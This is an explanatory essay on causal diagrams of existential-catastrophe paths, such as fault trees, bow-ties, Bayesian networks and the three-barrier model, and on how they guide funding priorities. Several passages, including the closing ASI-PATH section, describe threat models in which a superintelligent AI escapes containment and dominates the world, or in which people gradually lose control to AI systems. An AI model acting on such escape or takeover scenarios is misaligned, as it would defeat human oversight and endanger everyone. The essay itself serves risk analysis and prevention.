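# Causal diagrams of paths to existential catastrophe and their use in setting priorities

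## What a causal diagram of catastrophe is for

A causal diagram of existential catastrophe shows the steps by which an initial event could lead to human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers draw these diagrams to find points where someone could interrupt the sequence, and to decide which of those points deserve money and effort.

A causal diagram of catastrophe shows what would have to happen for a danger such as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, and where people could intervene. In *Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Aird, Shovelain and Kristoffersson (2020) discuss a similar case. They point out that it helps only a little to say that bioengineering could produce a new pathogen and that the pathogen could cause a pandemic. A pathogen may never leave the laboratory, and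 a pandemic may kill many people without ending civilisation. Separating these steps raises further questions about how dangerous the research is and how to reduce the risk. If pandemics rarely bring down civilisation, or if survivors of a collapse would probably rebuild, the research is less dangerous than it first appeared. If the danger comes from the spread of findings, it may be easier to change what scientists publish than to stop the research.

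The vocabulary is small. A node stands for an event or a condition. An arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. A path is a sequence of arrows leading from a first event to an existential catastrophe. Three nodes are enough for an example:

release of an engineered pathogen → global pandemic → human extinction

Each arrow means that one event could lead to the next, not that it must. The arrow into "global pandemic" represents a claim about contagion, which an epidemiologist could assess. The arrow into "human extinction" represents a claim that a disease could reach everybody or leave too few people to recover, and assessing it requires knowledge of food supplies and isolated populations. One claim could be true and the other false, and different actions affect each step. Developing treatments quickly could make the first step less likely, while well-stocked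 refuges could make the second less likely. The diagram has no arrow directly from release to extinction, which implies that a pathogen could cause extinction only through a pandemic. A critic who worries about a pathogen that destroys crops could dispute that specific assumption.

### Existential and global catastrophe

The last node on a path is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. This definition closely follows one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2013, which covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's 2020 definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", amounts to the same thing, since an extinct species has no potential left.

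In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains why philosophers haven't settled on one definition. Extinction alone is too narrow, because it leaves out a world dictatorship that technology has made permanent and a nuclear war whose survivors never get beyond subsistence. A definition based on the loss of humanity's "potential" covers both cases, but "potential" is itself hard to define. Suppose it means the best future that is still possible. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. The best possible future is still open, so this reading wrongly implies that humanity has lost no potential.

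Greaves prefers a definition based on expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. On this definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She acknowledges that "large" is vague, and would accept 90% or 50%. "Brings about" is harder to define. If people living under a dictatorship discovered that it was permanent, their estimate of the future's value would plummet, but the discovery would have caused none of the loss. Greaves therefore judges an event by what would happen if it occurred, not by what people would infer from learning that it had. Anyone drawing a causal diagram needs the same distinction to avoid treating a warning sign of collapse as a cause of it.

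These choices determine which paths a diagram includes. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) models only paths that end in extinction and explicitly excludes other permanent losses, so it leaves out a lasting dictatorship, however likely one may be.

A global catastrophe is severe harm on a worldwide scale from which recovery is still possible. Authors disagree widely on how severe the harm must be. *Extinction of the human species* cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. Extinction would pass either threshold, and *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* treats global and existential catastrophes as overlapping categories for similar reasons. Keeping them separate is more useful in a causal diagram,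 because a global catastrophe can then be a step towards an existential one.

### Lists of hazards and single probabilities

The older way to organise the subject is to list risks by their main cause, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Beard and Torres (2024) call this the etiological approach in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field. Such a list is useful for finding the right experts but a poor guide for choosing what to work on, partly because one entry can cover quite different sequences of events. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a decisive path, in which an uncontrollable superintelligence openly takes over, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken economic and political structures until they pass critical thresholds. Both come under "artificial intelligence", but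 a plan for containing a superintelligence might do very little to prevent the gradual weakening of those structures.

A list also separates hazards that share later steps. An asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption and the burning cities of a nuclear war could each put enough dust or soot into the air to block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. On a list they are separate entries, studied by astronomers, geologists and arms-control specialists. In a diagram their paths lead to a single node, worldwide crop failure, and a way to feed people through several dark years would help against all three. The early steps still need different measures, since telescopes can help detect asteroids but can't prevent a war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a contrasting case, in which natural and engineered pandemics might spread in the same way and attack the same systems but still call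 for different policies.

A causal diagram can include, as a node, a danger that has no obvious place on a list of large shocks, such as a civilisation's fragility. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas object to the field's attention to explosive catastrophes that could kill everyone at once. They observe that past civilisations could be so fragile that a small shock destabilised them.

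Beard and Torres criticize the etiological approach, in which researchers trace the route from trigger to disaster and then try to remove the trigger. They argue that this works only if the routes are few and simple enough to model, and the same criticism applies to causal diagrams. A row of five boxes may be just as crude as a list, but a colleague can see which box is missing.

The other rival to a diagram is a single number. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance that civilisation would survive the next hundred years at perhaps 50%. Beard and Torres think the figure has little scientific value, though they grant that it drew attention to the subject. Estimates for particular scenarios exist as well. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong with probabilities from 0.00003% to 5% for scenarios that could eventually cause irreversible collapse, a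 spread of more than a hundred thousandfold. Numbers like these may help someone choose between hazards. Even a perfectly accurate one, though, would not tell them what to do about the hazard they had chosen. Take the three-node path again, with invented figures for two imaginary worlds:

| | Release this century | Pandemic, given a release | Extinction, given a pandemic | Extinction by this path |
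| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless world | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Fragile world | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

Multiplying along each row gives the same total, 1 in 100,000. But the chance of a pandemic this century is 1 in 20 in the careless world and 1 in 10,000 in the fragile world. In the careless world, laboratories leak and humanity nearly always survives, so an obvious first project is better containment, which would also be worth having for ordinary public health reasons. In the fragile world, laboratories are already very good at containment, and the main weakness is humanity's ability to survive a pandemic. Halving any one factor halves the total in either world, so a funder needs to know which factor is cheapest to halve, and the total doesn't show that.

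### Where the method comes from

Engineers faced this problem first, and one of their tools was the fault tree, a diagram that works back from a bad outcome to the failures that could combine to cause it. According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs developed the technique for the US Air Force to evaluate the Minuteman missile's launch control system. Reactor specialists had wanted something similar for years. *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a 1953 memorandum from the statistics director at General Electric's plutonium works at Hanford. The director proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, examining each link, and combining the results. Eight months later the company realized that it couldn't get realistic probabilities, because its staff had trouble imagining all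 the possible paths to failure, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers knew the other group's field.

Fault trees made a second attempt possible. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission led a team of more than fifty, whose Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, came out in October 1975 as the first full-scope risk assessment of nuclear reactors. NRC historian Tom Wellock recounts what followed in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The study's executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data supported. An outside review committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disavowed the summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later, in 1979. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which the study had identified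 as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. This suggests that analysts can find the right weak points even when their estimate of the total risk shouldn't be trusted, though one accident doesn't vindicate the study's probabilities.

The method recovered, and its purpose changed. By 1982 the NRC's chairman was recommending risk assessment for setting priorities in research and inspections. NASA took longer, because an estimate early in the Apollo project put the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back so low that the agency gave up quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recommends fault trees mainly as an aid to decisions, because they help engineers rank the contributors to a failure and put resources where they reduce the risk most.

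Causal diagrams developed separately in statistics, beginning with the path diagrams that the geneticist Sewall Wright devised to estimate causal influences from data on animal breeding. Chen and Pearl (2015) date their introduction to 1921, while *Wright's path analysis* (2024) dates the invention to 1918 and attributes its cool reception partly to the statistician Karl Pearson, who rejected the idea of causation. Much later, the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave such diagrams exact rules. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) showed how to check whether a diagram's assumptions are enough to work out a causal effect from non-experimental data. Little of this carries over to extinction, because nobody has a sample of human extinctions to study. Diagrams can still serve as compact summaries of someone's qualitative assumptions, a more modest use that Greenland and Pearl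 also describe in *Causal Diagrams*.

The study of global catastrophic risk took shape with Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks and then new institutes, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. By 2018 some researchers in the field were dissatisfied with sorting risks by hazard. Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge classified them by the critical systems they threaten, the mechanisms that spread the harm, and the failures of prevention and mitigation that allow it. In January 2020 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues published a coarser scheme, intended to affect policy, that sorted risks by how each gets past three barriers: prevention, response and resilience. Aird and colleagues posted their general-purpose diagrams on 1 March 2020 and named the three-barrier paper as an influence. According to a note at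 the end of the post, they learned only afterwards of the bowtie method, a type of risk diagram with causes on one side of an event and consequences on the other.

The 2020 post gives reason to separate what a causal diagram of catastrophe shows from what it justifies concluding about priorities. Aird and colleagues say that they did not design their diagrams to produce quantitative estimates of risk or cost-effectiveness. Yet they list, among the diagrams' possible uses, making the case for putting substantial resources into every step along the paths. Their argument, which comes from the three-barrier paper, is that spending on any one barrier has diminishing returns, so once the cheap improvements there have been made, the next sum of money does more good at another. That may well be true, but it is a claim about costs, which the diagrams do not show.

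## The stages between a first event and an existential catastrophe

Aird and colleagues start from one case, a path by which bioengineering could lead to extinction, and then remove the biology so that the same boxes fit any dangerous technology. The basic diagram in their Convergence Analysis post has six stages:

development of hazardous information → spread of the information → implementation → harmful event → civilisational collapse → existential catastrophe

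The idea of hazardous information comes from Bostrom, who defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Aird and colleagues call information hazardous only if it could contribute to harm on a catastrophic scale, and they expect most of it to concern emerging technologies. Plans, ideologies and false information could follow the same route, since people would still have to think of them, pass them on and act on them. The benefits of sharing hazardous information may outweigh the risk, so it shouldn't necessarily be suppressed.

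"Development" means having ideas and making discoveries through research. "Spread" includes publishing the information, telling one friend, sending an email to the wrong address or losing a file to a hacker. A journal's publication policy would affect only deliberate sharing. "Implementation" means using the information in the real world, for example by stockpiling an engineered pathogen or running an AI system outside the laboratory. A stockpile counts even if it has not yet hurt anybody. Scientists, governments and companies do most of the work in all three stages, but bloggers and amateur biologists can do it too.

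A harmful event is one in which harm actually occurs, from a single death to a global catastrophe that kills billions. That is a very wide range for one box, and Aird and colleagues considered replacing it with a "global catastrophe" box or drawing both. Drawing both would probably have been better for assigning probabilities. A first infection is far less likely to end in collapse than a pandemic that has already killed a billion people, but a single arrow represents both.

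Civilisational collapse means a drastic and lasting fall in population, or in political, economic and social complexity, across nearly the whole world. Aird and colleagues adapted this definition from Jared Diamond's, which requires only "a considerable area". Under their version, the fall of a single empire is not a collapse. The last box, existential catastrophe, has roughly Bostrom's meaning, but the diagram best fits extinction, a collapse from which nobody recovers, and a series of repeated collapses.

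### Three shortcuts

Some dangers could skip stages, so Aird and colleagues add three shortcuts to the basic sequence.

One path runs straight from development to implementation. For example, military scientists who had created a dangerous pathogen could deliberately release it themselves. They might have told colleagues about it beforehand, and the release might publicise their methods, but the catastrophe would not depend on either. Stricter publication rules would therefore not prevent it. Stopping the research would still work, as would making the developers less willing or less able to use the pathogen.

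An accident during research can lead directly from development to a harmful event. For example, a pathogen could escape from a laboratory even if the staff had kept it secret and never intended to use it. Better laboratory safety helps prevent this, but secrecy and norms or treaties against deliberate use do not.

The remaining shortcut runs from a harmful event directly to existential catastrophe. Aird and colleagues give the example of a physics experiment that makes the Earth uninhabitable, which they chose because it is clear, not because they think it especially likely. No one would survive to rebuild, so seed banks and other preparations for recovery would not help.

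With the shortcuts added, there are three routes from research to a harmful event and two from there to an existential catastrophe, which makes six paths. Only one of them includes every stage. Suppose a foundation paid only for publication rules and seed banks. Publication rules affect only paths on which information spreads, and seed banks only paths that include a collapse. Two of the six paths have neither, so the foundation's money would not affect them. How much this matters depends on how likely those two paths are, which can't be determined by counting paths.

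A commenter on the post asked how to compare two people's diagrams of the same risk. Aird replied that one researcher might have overlooked the path directly from harm to existential catastrophe, or dismissed it as too unlikely to draw. A colleague who had drawn that arrow would notice the difference immediately. Two researchers could also draw identical diagrams but disagree completely about the probabilities. They would then have to discuss each arrow or write numbers on it to find where they differ.

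### Where interventions act

Aird and colleagues draw each intervention as a green arrow pointing at the step it targets. An intervention can make a step less likely, or it can change how the step happens so that the next one becomes less likely. For example, helping researchers choose better projects might stop a risky experiment, or it might mean that fewer groups do the experiment, more cautiously and on a less dangerous pathogen. Someone who looked only for ways to stop the research would miss the second benefit.

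They call an intervention "prevention" if it acts before any harm has occurred, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Information-related prevention changes what hazardous information people develop and spread, or how they do so. Examples are better information security and funding for technologies that reduce risk.
- Research-accident prevention includes laboratory safety and procedures to stop an AI system from getting out into the world without anyone having deployed it.
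- Implementation-related prevention reduces people's wish or ability to use the information. Governments might restrict access to equipment, for instance, or political change might make leaders less interested in turning a technology into a weapon.

Mitigation covers everything that lessens the harm after the first injury or death, up to a collapse or a direct existential catastrophe. Rapid development of treatments counts as mitigation even if it stops an outbreak from becoming a pandemic, because the treatments are unlikely to save the first patients. A public health official would probably call that preventing a pandemic. Neither usage is wrong, but people dividing a budget between "prevention" and "mitigation" need to know which one they are using.

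The last type of intervention improves the odds of recovery after a collapse. Some measures count as both mitigation and recovery. The main example is refuges, which are protected places where people could live through a catastrophe. They count as mitigation because humanity may never lose agriculture, industry or advanced technology if enough people survive in them with their skills and institutions intact. If a collapse happens anyway, the people in refuges can also help to regain what was lost. A seed bank counts only as recovery, since Aird and colleagues expect it to become useful only some time after the initial catastrophe is over.

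That last judgement depends on the path. If the catastrophe were a crop disease, farmers might need stored seeds of resistant varieties in time to avert a collapse, so the seed bank would count as mitigation too. It is therefore safer to classify measures separately for each path. On the shortcut from harm to existential catastrophe, a seed bank has no value, but a refuge could still save people from a pandemic that would otherwise kill everybody. No refuge on Earth would help if a physics experiment made the whole planet uninhabitable.

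### Other origins, and why the later stages look alike

Besides dangerous technology, the full diagram in the Convergence Analysis post has two other starting points, "other risky human actions" and natural events such as an asteroid impact. Both lead into the same harmful-event box. The example of another risky human action is a nuclear war in which advanced technology plays no important part. Aird and colleagues concede that such a war could fit the original sequence, because someone once had to develop and spread the information behind nuclear weapons. But that happened long ago, and a diagram about discoveries would be little use to a diplomat trying to prevent a war now.

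The early stages differ because their causes differ, and each cause needs its own kind of prevention. This is partly why the full diagram has a single prevention box where the earlier version had three. The same hazard can also begin in ways that call for different policies. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues contrast a pandemic that emerged because governments spent too little on veterinary surveillance with one that escaped from a research laboratory. More spending on surveillance of this kind might have prevented the first pandemic but not the second.

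Paths that begin differently start to share problems once the first harm occurs. Survivors need food, medicine and some form of working government whatever caused the harm. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, treats the aftermath of catastrophes as a single research topic because it holds that conditions for survivors could be similar under many scenarios. It draws on archaeology, climatology, demography and other fields to study how survivors could avoid extinction and rebuild.

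Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear wars could all cause crop failures, so Avin and colleagues conclude that ways to produce food without photosynthesis may deserve more attention than they would get from people who study one hazard at a time. They also caution that a measure that helps against several risks does not automatically deserve priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter. This caution applies equally to causal diagrams.

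They reached this conclusion by sorting scenarios according to critical system, spread mechanism and human failure, rather than by drawing a sequence. A critical system is anything whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form, from the cells of the body to food supply and public utilities. Harm can spread through air and water, through transport and communication networks, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and ideas. The human failures range from an individual's misjudgement of risk to weak international monitoring. In the asteroid case, the critical system is the food system, the spread mechanism is dust moving through the atmosphere, and the human failure is having no means of deflecting the asteroid. The scheme helps identify which experts to consult, but it is less useful for timing, and someone deciding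 when to act would still want a diagram that shows the order of events.

The later stages are only roughly alike across catastrophes. A refuge against a pandemic has to keep infected people out, while a refuge against years of darkness has to store a lot of food. One refuge could do both only if its builders had planned for it.

The diagrams also draw partly on *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, a 2019 paper by Seth Baum and 13 co-authors that covers much longer sequences. GCRI's announcement of the paper lists four courses that civilisation might take over millions or billions of years: it could stay about the same, collapse in a catastrophe, change fundamentally through radical technology, or expand beyond the Earth. The paper argues that the first is unlikely to last. Aird and colleagues examine the second in more detail, but their diagrams don't show what happens to a civilisation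 that collapses and recovers.

With all three origins included, the full diagram has eight boxes and ten paths. That is about as large as such a diagram should get, if one reader's experience is typical. The reader commented that they had once mapped every global risk since the beginning of evolution, found the result hard to read, and now thought that maps with fewer than ten elements suited people better. More detail therefore has to go into separate diagrams for particular risks, which Aird and colleagues encouraged others to make. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six risks from AI, listing a hazard, an event and a consequence for each. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass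 injury and death. This pathway ends at the harmful-event box of the full diagram, so anyone interested in existential catastrophe still has to explain how mass death would become permanent.

### Three barriers

Harmful events with some unprecedented feature happen all the time, and Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg began by asking why nearly all of them pose no risk of extinction. They attribute much of this to three barriers.

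Prevention is partly unplanned, because people tend to avoid and discourage whatever hurts them. A harmful process can get past this stage only if it needs very little human help or gets around this habit in some other way. Response begins when people recognise the harm and cooperate to limit it, so the process must obstruct their cooperation or already have too much momentum to stop. Resilience comes from people being spread across the planet, some with no outside contact for months and some with several years' worth of stored food. To be existential, a catastrophe must reach all of them or leave the survivors unable to recover.

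A risk passes these barriers in three phases, which the paper calls origin, scaling and endgame. Each phase has its own classes:

| Phase | Barrier | Classes of risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Prevention | Natural. If a few people cause it: unseen, accident or malicious. If many people cause it: latent, commons or conflict |
| Scaling | Response | Large, leverage or cascading |
| Endgame | Resilience | If it kills everyone directly: ubiquity, vector or agency. If it undermines long-term survival: habitat or capability |

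The classes for origin depend on how many people it takes to cause the harm, and on whether they foresaw or intended it. Unseen and latent risks are both unforeseen, but a few physicists could create an unseen risk, while a latent risk takes a whole society. Burning fossil fuels was a latent risk before anyone understood its effect on the climate. In a commons risk, many people know about the damage but carry on because they fail to coordinate. The classes for scaling depend on how the harm becomes global. A large risk is global from the start, a leverage risk grows in a few big jumps, and a cascading risk grows in many moderate steps, like an epidemic.

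In the endgame, a risk can kill everyone directly or indirectly. Among the direct risks, a ubiquity risk is present everywhere that people could live, people carry a vector risk with them, and an agency risk involves someone hunting down the survivors. Among the indirect risks, a habitat risk ruins the environment, and a capability risk removes some ability that society needs to survive in the long run. The distinction is not always sharp. A disaster that killed 99.9999% of eight billion people would leave about 8,000. Strictly, this is an indirect risk, since humanity would go extinct only if the survivors failed to recover. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that such a disaster must have some way of reaching nearly everyone, so the analysis of direct risks applies to it as well.

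Two of the five examples in their table involve nuclear war. In the first, a faulty warning system convinces a nuclear power that it is under attack. It launches its missiles, and the resulting nuclear winter makes farming impossible until humanity dies out. The origin is an accident, because people knew that false alarms could happen and nobody wanted one. The scaling is by leverage, since a few people connected to a chain of command can trigger enormous destruction. The endgame is a habitat risk. In the second example, a conventional proxy war is deliberately escalated to nuclear war. Some people survive but never rebuild, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills them. Here the origin is a conflict, the scaling is again by leverage, and the endgame is a capability risk.

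More reliable warning systems would help in the false-alarm case but might do very little in the other. Food that grows in the dark could save humanity from a nuclear winter, but not from losing the skills and institutions needed to rebuild.

### The formula for passing all three

The probability that a given risk causes extinction within some period is

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. The second factor, g, is the probability that it then gets past response and becomes a global catastrophe, given that a catastrophe has occurred. The third, e, is the probability that it gets past resilience and causes extinction, given a global catastrophe. In the imaginary careless world described earlier, c was 1 in 2, g was 1 in 10 and e was 1 in 5,000.

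The multiplication is exact, and it doesn't require the three barriers to be independent. Every extinction of this kind is also a global catastrophe, and every global catastrophe is also a catastrophe, so each event contains the next. The ordinary rules of probability then give

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(global catastrophe | catastrophe) × P(extinction | global catastrophe)

where the vertical bar means "given". If the failure of response also tends to weaken resilience, for instance because a war has destroyed food stores, the formula still holds as long as the estimate of e takes the destroyed stores into account. The common mistake would be to estimate e for the world as it is today, with its hospitals, ports and power stations still working.

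Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest measuring p up to a date such as 2100, but they also say that capability risks may take hundreds or thousands of years to cause extinction. The nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild would then add almost nothing to p, even if it happened next year and made extinction certain. It would be better to apply the deadline to the catastrophe and count the resulting extinction whenever it occurs.

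A factor close to 1 means a barrier does little against a given risk. A large asteroid that causes a catastrophe at all will almost certainly cause a global one, so its g is nearly 1. This is one reason Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend money on deflection and food security rather than on keeping the catastrophe from becoming global.

### How the two models fit together

The models divide the same sequence in different places. Aird and colleagues' model has a box for civilisational collapse, and mitigation continues until a collapse occurs. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues end the response phase at global catastrophe and put collapse inside the endgame, as an important type of capability risk. A refuge that keeps society working after a billion deaths is therefore mitigation in the first model and resilience in the second. Similarly, Aird and colleagues use rapid development of medical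 treatments as a standard example of mitigation, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss a treatment that would make a pandemic disease non-fatal as part of resilience. The latter acknowledge that the boundaries are not sharp and that one activity may help at several stages. These blurred boundaries do little harm within either model, but a funder who took "response" from one and "mitigation" from the other could count the same refuge twice or not at all.

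They also disagree about how useful refuges are. Aird and colleagues use refuges to illustrate an intervention that helps against many risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call disaster shelters an attractive option, but cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that new ones would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. Neither diagram shows how much new shelters would add, because that depends on how many of those people would survive a particular catastrophe and whether they could rebuild afterwards.

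An existential catastrophe can happen without a collapse, so the total risk includes both the product of the probabilities along the main sequence and the probability of the shortcut that bypasses the box for collapse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a global pandemic leads to collapse in 1 case in 100, and that humanity fails to recover from 1 collapse in 10. Suppose also that in 1 case in 10,000 the pandemic kills everyone without a distinct period of collapse. The path through collapse contributes 10 in 10,000 and the shortcut 1 in 10,000, a total of 11 in 10,000. If better preparation for recovery halved the failure rate, the total would fall to 6 in 10,000, a reduction of a little less than half. Such preparation would reduce the total by a smaller proportion if more of the risk came through the shortcut.

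Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same kind of addition for a different reason. They include irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation among their existential outcomes, as well as extinction. Institutions might hand over decisions to AI systems gradually until people had no realistic way of taking them back, without any catastrophe along the way. So they write the total as two terms:

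P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome | catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Leaving out the second term means assuming that its probability is zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues can use a single product because they consider only extinction and require every risk to pass through a global catastrophe first. Anyone who applied their formula to existential catastrophe in general would need to add the second term.

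Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that the conditional factors can mislead, because prevention changes which catastrophes remain and so can make recovery look less likely. Imagine 100 possible global pandemics, of which 90 are certain to leave humanity able to recover and 10 each have a 1 in 10 chance of causing extinction. On average, e is 1 in 100. Now suppose that better disease surveillance stops all 90 milder pandemics and five of the dangerous ones. For the five that remain, e is 1 in 10. Looking at e alone would suggest that resilience had become ten times worse, although the expected number of extinctions has fallen from 1 to 0.5. They therefore recommend comparing interventions by their effect on the whole risk, not just on the chance of recovery.

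## What the arrows mean in different kinds of diagram

The lines in a diagram mean different things in different notations, and an analyst has to know which meaning applies to compare interventions by their effect on the whole risk. In a fault tree, a line joins a failure to the larger failure it helps to produce. In a Bayesian network, an arrow may mean only that learning about one thing changes how likely another seems. An analyst who reads such an arrow as causal can badly overestimate what an intervention would achieve.

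Four notations recur in work on catastrophic risk:

| Notation | What the analyst puts in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault tree | One bad outcome, the failures that could produce it, and the AND and OR gates that join them | The smallest combinations of failures that are enough to produce the outcome, and its probability |
| Bow-tie | One undesired event, its causes and consequences, and the controls on each side | A chart of which causes and consequences have controls and which have none |
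| Bayesian network | Variables, arrows that never form a loop, and a table of probabilities for each variable | The probability of any variable, given whatever someone has observed about the others |
| Influence diagram | A Bayesian network, the available decisions, and a value for each outcome | The decision with the best expected result |

One invented example fits all four: a pathogen that might escape from a laboratory within the next year.

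### Fault trees

Engineers call a fault tree's bad outcome the top event, which here is the escape. The analyst asks what could produce it directly, then what could produce each of those failures, and stops at events simple enough to estimate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook*, a leading manual since 1981, calls this a deductive method. An event tree starts with one initiating event and works forward to its possible outcomes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines both as techniques for building scenarios, to which analysts then attach probabilities. The three-barrier formula, c × g × e, multiplies the probabilities along one branch of an event tree.

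Suppose the pathogen can escape in two ways. A worker could become infected and then leave because quarantine fails, or the equipment that sterilises waste could break down. An AND gate joins the infection to the quarantine failure, since both have to happen. An OR gate joins that combination to the breakdown, since either is enough. If the failures are independent, meaning that one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the formulas are

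AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In the OR formula, each 1 − p is the probability that a failure does not happen. Their product is the probability that no failure happens, and subtracting it from 1 gives the probability of at least one failure. If an infection has a 10% chance, a quarantine failure 20% and a breakdown 1%, the AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The OR gate then gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0298, so the chance of an escape is just under 3%.

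*An introduction to fault tree analysis* explains that the method can also list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures that are enough to cause the top event, without using any probabilities. The laboratory has two. One contains the infection and the quarantine failure, and the other contains only the breakdown. A cut set with a single member means that piece of equipment has no backup, which is useful to know even if all the percentages are guesses.

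### Bow-ties

A bow-tie diagram puts the escape in the middle. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes how to draw one. Causes such as an infected worker go on the left, and preventive controls such as quarantine go between the causes and the escape. Consequences such as a local outbreak go on the right, and reactive controls such as contact tracing go between the escape and the consequences. More elaborate versions add conditions that could make a control fail, such as a staff shortage. The left half is roughly a fault tree and the right half roughly an event tree, usually without gates or numbers.

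A bow-tie is quick enough to draw in an interview. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) had 35 IBM developers each draw one for a single risk that their team had tried to reduce in an AI agent product. The controls often limited the autonomy that made the agents useful, and the developers lacked reliable ways to check whether the controls worked. A bow-tie has no place for evidence that a control works, so a full chart can look reassuring even when the controls are poor.

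Koessler and Schuett recommend the bow-tie for its simplicity but point out that it represents causes as a straight chain and leaves out interactions. They consider it unsuitable for risks such as competition between companies, where one company's haste leads another to cut corners. They also suspect that it often only records what people already know.

### Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

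The laboratory's fault tree treats infection and quarantine failure as independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 4 chance that the laboratory will be short of staff this year. With too few staff, the chance of an infection is 22% and the chance that quarantine fails is 50%. With enough staff, the figures are 6% and 10%. The averages are still 10% and 20%, so an engineer who checked each failure separately would find nothing wrong with the fault tree. But the probability that both happen is

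0.25 × 0.22 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.032

This is 60% higher than the 0.02 that the AND gate gave. Engineers call two failures with one origin a common-cause failure, and the NASA handbook by Stamatelatos and colleagues discusses at length how to include such failures in a fault tree. An analyst can include them only after thinking of the shared cause.

In a Bayesian network, the shortage is simply another node, with arrows to infection and to quarantine failure. Each node has a table of probabilities that depends on its parents, the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the right entry from every table gives the probability of any complete course of events:

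P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The calculation also works backwards. If an inspector learns that a worker was infected and that quarantine failed, the probability of a staff shortage rises from 25% to 86%. An ordinary fault tree calculation gives only the chance of the top event. Bayesian networks can require large tables, however, because a yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no parents needs 32 probabilities. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), cybersecurity researchers have proposed adding Bayesian networks to their models of financial loss so that they can represent attacks in more detail and include expert judgement about attackers' motives and abilities.

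An influence diagram adds a square for a decision, here whether to hire more staff, and a diamond for the value of the outcome. If hiring ruled out a shortage, the chance of an escape by either route would fall from 4.2% to 1.6%. If an escape would cost $1 billion, the extra staff would save about $26 million a year on average, so hiring them would be worthwhile if they cost less than that.

Arrows in an influence diagram have two meanings, depending on where they point, and neither has to be causal. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, call an arrow into a decision an information arc. It means the person deciding will know the value of the earlier node when making the choice. An arrow into any other node is a relevance arc, which represents probabilistic dependence.

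### ASI-PATH, a model from 2016

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, combined a fault tree with an influence diagram. Their model, ASI-PATH, concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In the model's scenario, which reflects how many researchers pictured the danger at the time, people build a "seed" AI. This AI repeatedly improves its own hardware or software until it becomes superintelligent, a process known as takeoff. It gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe, possibly human extinction.

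In the fault tree, this can happen only if six conditions all hold:

1. Superintelligence is possible by this route.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

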